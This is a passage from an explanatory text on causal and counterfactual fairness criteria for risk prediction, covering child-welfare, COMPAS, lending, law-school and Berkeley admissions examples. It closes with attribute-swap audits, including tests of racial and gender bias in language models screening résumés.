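| Rates based on Y⁰ | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, group 0 | 50% | 64% |
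| False negatives, group 1 | 50% | 58% |
| False positives, group 0 | 33% | 34% |
| False positives, group 1 | 33% | 30% |

Group 0 had already received less help, and after the repair the scores were also more likely to miss its members who needed help.

Coston and colleagues found a similar problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the recorded outcome was whether anyone called about the same child again within six months. A model trained on this outcome underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had helped. If staff investigated the half of calls that this model scored highest, they would miss nearly half of the children whom social workers later removed from their homes. If they instead used a model trained to predict Y⁰, they would investigate 73% of those children's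 cases. Removal is an imperfect test because it assumes that social workers judged the danger correctly, but it is used here because the true Y⁰ is unknown for every family that staff investigated.

Recorded outcomes also distorted a comparison between races in the hotline data. The model of Y⁰ seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged against those outcomes, because black families were more likely to get an intervention that reduced their risk. It was well calibrated for both black and white families when Coston and colleagues judged it against estimates of what would have happened without the intervention.

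### Estimating what would have happened

Coston and colleagues did not give a way to build a predictor that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, supplied one by adapting Hardt and colleagues' repair. The error rates and the cost now refer to Y⁰, which the method has to estimate for everyone who got the intervention. This takes three assumptions:

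- Consistency. The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision that the person actually received. This also means that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.
- Positivity. Everyone has some chance of not getting the intervention.
- Ignorability. Among people with the same features, group and prediction, the decision has nothing to do with Y⁰. It fails if the decision maker knew something relevant that the data leave out.

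Under these assumptions, people who did not get the intervention can stand in for similar people who did. Let μ be the estimated chance of a bad outcome for someone with given characteristics who gets no help, and let π be the estimated chance that such a person gets help. Mishler and colleagues replace the unknown Y⁰ with

φ = μ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ).

For someone who got help (D = 1), φ equals μ. For someone who didn't, φ is μ plus a correction for how far μ was from the actual outcome. If 60% of similar people got help, that error is multiplied by 1/0.4 = 2.5, because each person without help represents 2.5 similar people. The method is "doubly robust", meaning errors in μ do little damage if π is accurate, and vice versa. It offers no protection if ignorability is false, and we can't tell from the data whether it is.

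Mishler and colleagues tried the method on ProPublica's COMPAS data, with 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants. The intervention was detention, and Y⁰ was whether a defendant would reoffend if released. They allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points in each error rate:

| Estimated rates based on Y⁰ | COMPAS | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False positives, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
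| False negatives, black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 53% | 41% |

The repair changed 9% of the predictions and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. It narrowed the gap in false positives mostly by labelling more white defendants as high risk, and did little to reduce false positives among black defendants. The objection to levelling down therefore still applies when the outcome used is counterfactual.

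These figures illustrate the method better than they describe COMPAS. The data do not record who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They could adjust only for defendants' sex, age, number of earlier crimes and seriousness of the charge. Judges know much more about defendants, so ignorability is doubtful, and the researchers declined to draw strong conclusions about the tool.

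On the hotline data, the repair could satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and still produce a useless predictor. It flagged almost nobody when false positives mattered more than 1.5 times as much as false negatives, and everybody when false negatives mattered more than twice as much as false positives.

A fair prediction also doesn't guarantee a fair decision, because judges and social workers can ignore a score or combine it with other information. Mishler and colleagues show that counterfactual equalized odds carries over to the decision if that other information is independent of the score and the group among people with the same Y⁰. They still think the criterion is useful, because the observational version can do harm even when decision-makers follow the score exactly.

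In their example, a school district tutors 60% of the minority students who need it and 40% of the majority students who do. The district adopts a predictor that satisfies observational equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. If tutoring always works, the tutored students pass, so the predictor flags only 10% of them. As a result, it flags 38% of the minority students who would fail without a tutor and 52% of the majority students who would. If tutors then go only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who get one falls from 60% to at most 38%.

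### Using both potential outcomes

Two people can face the same risk without an intervention and differ in whether it would do any good. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore compare people with the same pair of potential outcomes. They consider a judge who decides whether to detain someone after an arrest, where Y = 1 means that the person commits a new crime before the case ends. There are four types of people:

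- Safe people commit no new crime either way.
- Preventable cases commit one only if released.
- Dangerous people commit one either way, since crimes can also happen in detention.
- Backlash cases commit one only if detained.

Principal fairness holds if the decision is independent of the protected attribute within each type. Imai and Jiang give an example in which the judge detains 80% of dangerous people, 50% of preventable and backlash cases, and 20% of safe people in both groups. These decisions satisfy principal fairness but violate counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in one group (66%) and 160 of 260 in the other (62%). The rates differ because dangerous people, whom the judge detains more often, make up a larger share of the 290 than of the 260.

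The two criteria agree when everyone has the same Y¹, as in the example with 50 people at risk in each group, where help always worked. When the intervention works for only some people, the choice between the criteria depends on whether that difference should affect the decision. It plausibly should when tutors are scarce, because a tutor cannot help a student who would fail even with tutoring. But as Mishler and colleagues point out, child welfare staff must investigate whenever a child seems to be in danger, however likely it is that stepping in will work. Y⁰ alone is then the relevant outcome.

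Principal fairness is also harder to check, because nobody's type is fully known. Imai and Jiang estimate how common each type is by assuming ignorability for both potential outcomes and monotonicity, which means that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime and so rules out backlash cases. Monotonicity is a strong assumption here, because a person in jail can lose a job or a home.

### Changing the decision or changing the attribute

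The counterfactuals in this section change the decision and leave the protected attribute alone. Counterfactual equalized odds depends on what would have happened to a black defendant if the judge had released him, and not on what would have happened if he had been white. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sort causal criteria into two families on this basis, and criticise both:

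| Family | What the counterfactual changes | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how decisions affect disparities | The decision | Counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual predictive parity, principal fairness |
| Limits on how protected attributes affect decisions | The attribute | Counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness |

One example is a college that chooses applicants by race and test score. Counterfactual equalized odds requires that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admit the same share from each race, and likewise among those who would not. (For a lender, the corresponding groups would be applicants who would repay if given a loan and those who would not.) Counterfactual predictive parity requires that the same share of rejected applicants from each race would have graduated if admitted. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, requires that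 applicants with a given race and score have the same chance of admission as they would if their race had been different. Path-specific fairness restricts only some of the ways race can affect the decision.

To estimate Y⁰, a researcher needs to know how earlier decisions affected outcomes, and can sometimes learn this from people who happened to get different decisions. Estimating what would have happened under another race or sex instead requires a model of how that attribute shaped everything else in the data.

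The names are easy to confuse. Coston and colleagues use "counterfactual fairness" for their own criteria, which they distinguish from Kusner and colleagues'. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, which describes a software library from Amazon, uses "counterfactual equalized odds" for measures that do change the attribute. These measures split a gap in error rates into parts due to the attribute directly, to its effects on other features, and to causes it shares with those features. A predictor could do well on these measures and badly on Coston and colleagues' criterion, or the reverse.

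### What happens to people afterwards

Even a correctly measured outcome doesn't show whether a decision left people better off. Hardt, who helped to propose equal opportunity, also worked on a study that tests whether it benefits the people it should protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, consider borrowers whose credit scores rise if they repay a loan and fall if they default. They compare a bank that simply maximises profit with one that must also satisfy either demographic parity or equal opportunity. (They do not analyse equalized odds.)

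Suppose that repaying raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. Suppose also that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so that it profits only if the chance is above 80%. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. If the bank starts with the best applicants, the group's average score changes as follows:

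| Loans to the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 (maximum profit) | +7.0 |
| 50 | +8.5 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3.5 |

Some extra lending helps the group, because the bank is more cautious than its applicants need to be. Beyond 50 loans, each additional loan lowers the average. At 60 loans the group still gains, but less than it would under a bank that cared only about profit. At 80 it is worse off than if the bank had made no loans.

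Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Either criterion can do harm in a setting where the other does good. If the bank accepts 80% of a much larger group, it will not want to change its policy there, so under demographic parity it will move towards 80 loans in the smaller group. Equal opportunity will have the same effect if 86% of the repayers in the larger group get loans, because reaching 86% of the repayers in the smaller group takes 80 loans.

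Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This can happen when a profit-maximising bank accepts fewer people from that group than from the other, but lends to a larger share of those who would repay. The bank may then equalize the true positive rates by making fewer loans to that group.

By contrast, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score in this model, because the model assumes that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. That assumption would not hold for a lender that profits from fees on bad loans. The model also assumes that refusal leaves a score unchanged, that people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group, and that only one round of lending matters. Liu and colleagues tested the model on credit scores from 2003 and found results in line with their theory, but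 they calculated the effects on borrowers from assumed changes in score rather than observing them.

Bias in the data can make equalized odds hard to measure, but it can also strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If the bank underestimates the scores of the disadvantaged group, it lends too little to that group under every policy. A criterion that leads it to lend more to the group is then less likely to make it lend too much.

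Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that wants to help a group should do so directly, by choosing the policy that raises the group's average score most while keeping the loss of profit within a limit. In the example above, the bank would make 50 loans if the lost profit stayed within that limit. It would need a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, but not a model of how race or sex affects the rest of their lives.

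Later work has turned this idea into training methods. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), designers define a measure of a model's later effects on people, and the model counts as fair only if that measure stays within set limits. Designers can impose ordinary fairness criteria at the same time. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that first learn from past data, then estimate a decision's delayed impact from what happened next, and use that estimate to choose later decisions. It also notes that the pool of applicants can change for reasons unrelated to the decisions, such as a shift in the economy, so a lender has to keep checking a model that was fair at first.

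Most of this research assumes that the decision maker eventually learns everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues instead study a lender that sees repayment outcomes only for the people it accepts, and whose repeated decisions change applicants' later prospects. Their algorithm keeps the estimated gap between groups small in each round and encourages the lender to lend to applicants it knows little about. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a program with access to every outcome. The researchers could run these tests because they had generated the missing outcomes themselves, which a real lender cannot do.

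## Counterfactual fairness

To check whether a predictor is counterfactually fair, we have to work out what prediction each person would have received if their protected attribute had been different. This requires a set of equations as well as a causal diagram.

### Structural equations and the three steps

A structural causal model consists of observed variables, background variables and equations. The background variables, written U, affect the observed ones, but nothing in the model affects them. Each observed variable has one equation, which calculates it from its direct causes and from background variables. The equations and the values of a person's background variables therefore determine all of that person's observed variables.

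In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict how many accidents drivers will have. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. The insurer can see a car's colour but not how aggressive its owner is. Suppose the equations are

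- X = 2A + U
- Y = 3U.

A is 1 for drivers in the group that prefers red and 0 for other drivers, and each group contains half of all drivers. U is aggressiveness, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of A. X measures how red a driver's car is, and Y is the driver's accident rate compared with the average.

Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 2.5. Kusner and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in working out a counterfactual in three steps:

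1. Infer the person's background factors from the evidence ("abduction"). Since 2.5 = 2 × 1 + U, her aggressiveness is U = 0.5.
2. Set A to another value ("action"). The insurer sets A = 0 and leaves the other equations alone.
3. Recompute everything that follows ("prediction"). Her car would have had a redness of 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and her accident rate would still have been 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The evidence in this example determines U exactly. In other cases, the evidence often only makes some values of U more likely than others, so the first and third steps produce probability distributions instead of single numbers.

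### The definition

Let Ŷ(a, U) be the prediction that someone with background factors U would receive if A had the value a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for all features x and any attribute value a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a′ that A can take.

The left side is the chance that a person with these features and this attribute receives the prediction y. The right side is the chance that the same person would have received it with the attribute a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual features and attribute, because these are the evidence about U. If A affects X, the prediction on the right side uses the features the person would have had with a′, not their actual features.

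The definition compares probabilities, so it allows a predictor to use randomness. A lender that flips a new coin for every applicant satisfies it, since each applicant's chance of a loan would be the same in either group, even if the coin would have landed differently. Kusner and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the two predictions themselves must be equal with probability 1. The versions are equivalent for predictors that add no randomness of their own. Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed the criterion, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a counterfactually fair predictor can be useless, and the coin flip is an example.

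### Predictors built from what the attribute doesn't affect

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are not descendants of A, meaning variables that A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that this is sufficient.

For the proof, let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A, and take a person whose background factors are u. Changing A from a to a′ doesn't change W, because W's causes include neither A nor any descendant of A. If they did, W would be a descendant too. A predictor that depends only on such variables therefore gives the same result in both cases, whatever u is. Both sides of the definition use the same evidence and so the same distribution of U, so the distributions of predictions are equal.

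In the lender's diagram, savings are not a descendant of A, so a score based only on savings would be counterfactually fair, but one that added points for certain postcodes would not. A predictor may also use anything the lender can infer about the background variables, because these are never descendants of A.

The lemma awkwardly allows a predictor to use the causes of A. Someone's race does not affect their mother's race, so a lender that protected only the applicant's race could use the mother's. Kusner and colleagues blame the list of protected attributes, which they say should then include the mother's race too. Silva adds that the definition doesn't require anyone to protect every cause of a protected attribute. Choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement that must be made before the definition is applied.

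### How using the attribute can make a prediction fair

A predictor can also use descendants of A if their effects cancel out. The insurer can achieve this by using A itself.

Suppose the insurer first leaves A out and fits a straight line that predicts Y from X with the smallest average squared error. The slope of this line is the covariance of X and Y, a measure of how they vary together, divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3, because X and Y have only U in common. A has a variance of 1/4, so X has a variance of 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 2. The slope is 3/2 = 1.5, and the line is

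Ŷ = 1.5X − 1.5 = 3A + 1.5U − 1.5.

Changing a person's protected attribute A from 0 to 1 raises their prediction by 3. Members of the group that likes red cars would pay more for insurance even though they have no more accidents than others. The predictor satisfies fairness through unawareness, but it introduces unfairness into a situation that had none.

If the insurer uses both X and A, the best fit is

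Ŷ = 3X − 6A = 3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U.

The prediction no longer changes with A. To isolate aggressiveness, the insurer needs to know a driver's group and subtract the part of X that comes from that group's taste in cars. The new predictor is also more accurate, with zero error in this simplified world, compared with an average squared error of 4.5 for the line based on X alone. It also satisfies demographic parity here, though counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ in general.

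Adding A works here because A has no effect on accidents. Suppose that members of group 1 live near more dangerous roads, so that Y = 3U + A. The best fit is then 3X − 5A, which equals 3U + A, so the same person's prediction changes by 1 when A changes. To be counterfactually fair, the insurer would have to ignore the roads and predict from U alone, which would make its predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues find the same problem when a university predicts its students' later success and discrimination affects that success directly.

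### The same person or a similar one

The table below compares the driver with A = 1 and X = 2.5 to her counterfactual self and to a driver in group 0 whose car is equally red.

| | U | Prediction from X alone | Prediction from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver (A = 1, X = 2.5) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| The same driver if A were 0 (X = 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Another driver (A = 0, X = 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

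The predictor that leaves out A gives the two drivers with equally red cars the same prediction, but it would have given the first driver a different prediction had she belonged to the other group. The counterfactually fair predictor would have given her the same prediction in either group, but it gives the second driver a much higher one because a very red car is stronger evidence of aggression in someone whose group has no special liking for red.

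Kusner and colleagues give an example in which X = A + U and the predictor is λU, where λ is any nonzero number. Among people with the same X = x, those with A = 1 have U = x − 1 and those with A = 0 have U = x. Their predictions differ by λ, so anyone comparing people with the same features would find an effect of A. But changing a person's A would leave their U unchanged, so A has no effect on their prediction.

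Averages over a whole group can also hide effects on individuals. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) describes a rule under which half of the population gets a positive prediction only if A = 1 and the other half only if A = 0. Setting A to either value for everyone gives 50% of people a positive prediction, so A has no average effect. Yet changing any one person's A would reverse their prediction.

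### Three levels of assumption

Nobody gives an insurer the equation X = 2A + U. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption for building a counterfactually fair predictor, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The designer has to know which variables A affects but needs no equations. There are often few such variables, because race and sex affect so much of what lenders and schools record.
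- Level 2 adds hidden background variables, such as a student's knowledge, which influence the observed ones without fully determining them. The designer relies on expertise in the subject to choose them and uses the data to estimate how likely each value is for each person.
- Level 3 assumes that the equations are exact once they include an error term for each person, as in X = 2A + U. The designer calculates that term by subtracting the effect of A from the observed value, and uses it as an input. This retains the most information.

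If U is uncertain, the training procedure draws several plausible values of it for each person in the data. It then trains the predictor on these values and on any observed variables that A doesn't affect. A new person's prediction is the predictor's average output over that person's plausible values of U.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) work at Level 2 because complete causal models are rarely available in practice. In their example, a student's marks for homework and class participation depend on ability, gender and luck, such as sitting beside a distracting neighbour. They infer ability from the student's marks, change the gender, and then draw new marks at random from the distribution for students of that gender and ability. Luck therefore does not carry over into the counterfactual. At Level 3, the student would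 keep the distracting neighbour, because the error term includes everything particular to that student.

Data can't establish which equations are right, even with perfect experiments, because nobody can observe the same driver in both groups. The equation X = 2A + U implies that belonging to group 1 makes every driver's car redder by exactly 2. Silva explains that an equation with a separate error term for each value of A could fit all the same data. Suppose each driver's two error terms are unrelated. The driver with A = 1 and X = 2.5 would still have a prediction of 3X − 6A = 1.5. In group 0, however, her car might have had any redness typical of that group, so her prediction could easily have been −3 or 3, and the predictor would no longer be counterfactually fair.

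Kusner and colleagues accept that parts of a causal model can't be tested. They call these parts conjectures, which the model's designers should revise if new measurements contradict them. Loftus and colleagues see writing the assumptions down as an advantage because other people can then criticise them. It is an advantage, but it doesn't help an applicant find out whether a lender's equations are true of her.

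### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey by the Law School Admission Council, which covered 163 American law schools and 21,790 students. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT). The protected attributes were race and sex. The researchers believed that both affected GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, so they had no usable variables for a Level 1 predictor.

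For Level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable called knowledge affects all three results and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they estimated how race and sex affect GPA and LSAT, and used what was left of each score after subtracting those effects. They compared both with two ordinary predictors, using four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing:

| Predictor | What it uses | Typical error (root mean square) |
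|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | GPA and LSAT minus the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |

The Level 3 predictor's error was about 5% larger than the full predictor's, and the other fair predictor's was about 6% larger. Level 3's stronger assumptions would suggest that it should be the more accurate of the two. If first-year grades are biased, these figures overstate the accuracy a school would lose by using a fair predictor, because reproducing the bias raises the full predictor's measured accuracy.

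To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and with different ones. They then compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing students' race shifted the full predictor's distribution, but changing their sex hardly affected it. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. Sex made little difference because it had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model.

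The researchers applied this test only to the full and unaware predictors. The two fair predictors were fair by construction if their causal models were right. Kusner and colleagues defend the procedure by noting that researchers routinely evaluate causal methods on simulated data that fit the methods' assumptions. Simulation is a reasonable way to find out how a method performs with limited data, but it can't establish that knowledge is independent of race. If one group went to worse schools, its members may have learned less, and then knowledge is a descendant of race and Fair K is not counterfactually fair. The study therefore measures the criterion's loss of accuracy much better than its gain in fairness.

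### Allowing some routes of influence

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute, but some effects may be acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. When the statistician Peter Bickel and others examined each department separately, they found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

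The same pattern appears with two imaginary departments, one that admits 60% of its applicants and another that admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 35% of women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the overall admission rates are 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44% for men and 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 34% for women. When a gap like this disappears or reverses within subgroups, it is called Simpson's paradox.

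These admissions are not counterfactually fair if sex affects the choice of department. Some women who applied to the harder department would have chosen the easier one had they been men, and would have had a better chance of admission. But someone who thinks applicants choose freely may accept this influence, and object only if a department treats men and women differently.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different only along the unfair pathways. Along the permitted pathways, the attribute keeps its actual value. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if every pathway counts as unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

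Loftus and colleagues write the condition for a version of Berkeley in which sex affects an applicant's department C and also, unfairly, their funding F. An applicant's department may affect their funding, and all three variables may affect the prediction. The criterion requires

Ŷ(a′, F(a′, C(a)), C(a)) and Ŷ(a, F(a, C(a)), C(a))

to have the same distribution, given the applicant's actual features and sex. For a woman, a′ means male. The first expression keeps the department she chose as a woman, gives her the funding a man in that department would have had, and presents her to the predictor as a man.

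If all the equations are linear, Chiappa and Gillam can subtract the unfair effects from an ordinary prediction. Suppose unfair treatment lowers group 1's test marks by 4 points. Each point adds 0.5 to a college's prediction directly and 0.1 by raising the student's coursework mark. Membership of group 1 also lowers the prediction directly by 1. The total unfair effect is −4 × 0.6 − 1 = −3.4, so the college adds 3.4 to the prediction for every member of group 1. Each student still gets credit for her own marks. An earlier method that Chiappa and Gillam criticise averages over variables such as the test mark, which discards the information the mark gives about the individual.

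Which routes to allow is a moral question, and people disagree about it even in the Berkeley case. Kusner and colleagues are willing to treat the choice of department as free. Bickel's study concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. Loftus and colleagues take this as a reason the outcome might be unfair even if no admissions committee discriminated.

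The factual question is also harder to answer than the usual account suggests. Comparing men and women within a department works only if no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that an applicant's state of residence might be such a factor, and Bhadane and colleagues add technical skill as another possibility. For example, if only exceptionally skilled women apply to a department, while men of all skill levels do, then admitting both sexes at the same rate holds women to a higher standard.

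Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such hidden causes and derived a condition the data must meet if sex had no direct effect on admission. For each department, two numbers must add up to no more than 1. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for those who applied there and were rejected. Data from the six largest departments met this condition easily, with no violation in a million simulated draws.

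But passing this test does not rule out discrimination, and the researchers conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data. The condition is also easy to meet. If a department attracts less than half of the applicants of each sex, both numbers are below one half and it passes however it treats men and women. Allowing some routes of influence makes the criterion more morally acceptable, but it requires separating the effects of different routes, which may not be possible with the available records.

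### The opportunity to become qualified

The moral case for counterfactual fairness draws on the difference between formal and substantive equality of opportunity. Formal equality requires that anyone may apply for a position and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. Substantive equality also requires that everyone has had enough opportunity to acquire the qualifications. Suppose a graduate school admits students by their results on a difficult test, and members of a disadvantaged minority do badly because they can't afford the preparation. If the test accurately identifies the best-prepared applicants, the school satisfies formal equality but still violates substantive equality.

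A counterfactually fair predictor could correct for this by estimating what each applicant would have achieved in either group. Silva describes two candidates with the same grade, one of whom has a disability that makes studying harder. Suppose both scored 160 on an exam, but the candidate with the disability would have scored 170 without it, and the other would have scored 150 with it. A predictor that averages each candidate's two possible scores gives the candidate with the disability 165 and the other 155. The first prediction is higher because that candidate overcame a greater obstacle, a difference that the actual scores don't show.

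Counterfactual fairness and substantive equality can each hold without the other. Counterfactual fairness protects people only from disadvantages that follow from a specified list of attributes. Suppose a law school's applicants come from two colleges with the same racial mix, and only one offered a pre-law course. If the law school favours people who took the course, its decisions can be counterfactually fair with respect to race, because race had no influence on who could take it, even though students at the other college never had the opportunity.

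A selection rule can satisfy substantive equality without being counterfactually fair. Suppose an internship requires fluent Spanish and selects interns by a Spanish test. Every applicant had the chance to learn the language at school, so the test satisfies substantive equality. But many Hispanic applicants also speak Spanish at home, and some of them would not have been fluent had they belonged to another group, so the test is not counterfactually fair. A path-specific version of counterfactual fairness could permit the influence of ethnicity on language, but only after someone had decided that this influence was fair.

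The criterion may not help the people it favours. Silva considers a borrower whose customers are prejudiced against her ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction is based on how her business would do without that prejudice, but she still faces the prejudice and the higher risk of default it causes. Silva replies that a bank could still screen out extreme cases using ordinary predictions, and that governments or charities could share the losses so that they don't fall mainly on the borrower. This is a good answer only where such support exists.

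### But-for causation

The but-for test in law is similar. Under this test, one thing caused another in a particular case if the second would not have happened without the first. If a woman was refused a loan that she would have received had she been a man, her sex was a but-for cause of the refusal. Kusner and colleagues also relate counterfactual fairness to "actual causes", the causes of a particular event, and say that A should not be an actual cause of anyone's prediction.

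A legal complaint, however, begins with a decision that someone has already made. The corresponding probability is

P(Ŷ(a′, U) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y),

the chance that the decision would have been different, given the person's features, their attribute and the decision they received. Kusner and colleagues consider this useful for examining an existing process. They don't use it to design a new predictor, because a designer cannot treat the output of a predictor that doesn't exist yet as evidence about U.

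Discrimination law also distinguishes between ways an attribute can affect an outcome. Causal inference researchers Plečko and Bareinboim read disparate treatment as implying a direct arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome, and disparate impact as requiring only some path between them. On this reading, the insurer's two predictors raise different legal concerns. The predictor that uses only the redness of the car has no direct arrow from A, but drivers in group 1 pay more because of their group. The predictor that also uses A has a direct arrow, although every driver would have paid the same price in the other group.

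## Changing the attribute in the input instead of in the world

An auditor can test the car insurer's two predictors without a causal model by changing the entry for A in a driver's file, leaving the redness of the car alone, and running each predictor again. The predictor that uses only redness passes this attribute-swap test because A is not one of its inputs. The predictor that uses both A and redness fails, even though it is the counterfactually fair one. For the driver with A = 1 and X = 2.5, changing A raises its output from 1.5 to 7.5.

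Researchers call both tests counterfactual. Suppose a predictor calculates f(A, X) from a person's attribute and features, and ignore randomness and uncertainty about background factors. For someone with attribute a and features x, the tests require:

- attribute swap: f(a, x) = f(a′, x)
- counterfactual fairness: f(a, x) = f(a′, x′), where x′ stands for the features the person would have had with the attribute a′.

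The conditions are the same if the attribute affects none of the features.

### One résumé, two tests

Suppose that employers in some industry are slow to hire women, and that this costs each woman two years of experience. A screening program gives 10 points for each year of experience and invites everyone with at least 70 points to an interview. Another program does the same but adds 20 points if the name on the résumé is a woman's. One applicant has six years of experience:

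| | Years | Experience only | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her résumé | 6 | 60 | 80 |
| Her résumé with a man's name | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| The résumé she would have had as a man | 8 | 80 | 80 |

The program that counts only experience passes the swap test, because changing the name on an application doesn't change the program's decision. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the woman it rejected would have got an interview if she had been a man. The corrected program is counterfactually fair but fails the swap test, so an auditor who used only that test would report it for favouring women.

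Swapping only the attribute can also produce a combination of traits that is rare or absent in the population. Popoola and Sheppard (2025) point out in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that changing a loan applicant's race but not their zip code ignores segregation and may produce such a combination. They instead compare each applicant with the most financially similar real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome. They don't claim that this match is a causal counterfactual.

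### Names on job applications

The swap test comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. In Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study of job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively black names lowered the contact rate in that experiment by 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives 1.6 points for a comparison within employers and occupations.

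Because researchers assign the names to applications at random, a difference in callbacks beyond sampling error must be an effect of the names. This is strong evidence of how employers respond to applications that differ only in the name. It isn't evidence of how race affected real applicants' schooling and work history, because the researchers invented the histories on the applications. It also doesn't isolate race completely, since a name can suggest education, income or citizenship too. The result is an average, because a researcher can't show one recruiter the same application twice with different names and expect two independent judgements.

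A computer program can process a résumé twice without the first run affecting the second, so an auditor can compare its decisions before and after changing a protected attribute. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, cites Kusner and colleagues but openly replaces their criterion with "a narrower but answerable question". Barach's method changes the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, keeps the features classed as merit, and checks whether the decision changes. It needs access to the program but no causal model. When Barach corrected the decisions that changed, selection rates became more equal but still fell short of the four-fifths standard. The merit features, which the method leaves unchanged, were correlated with the protected attributes.

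### What swap tests of language models have found

A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text to respond to prompts, can be given a résumé and asked whether to interview the applicant. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen such models on 24,024 pairs of applications they created for real job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name, and each model had to answer yes or no.

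GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back white-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than black-named ones. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured black-named applicants, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the newer models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex. The researchers suspect that changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from before those changes.

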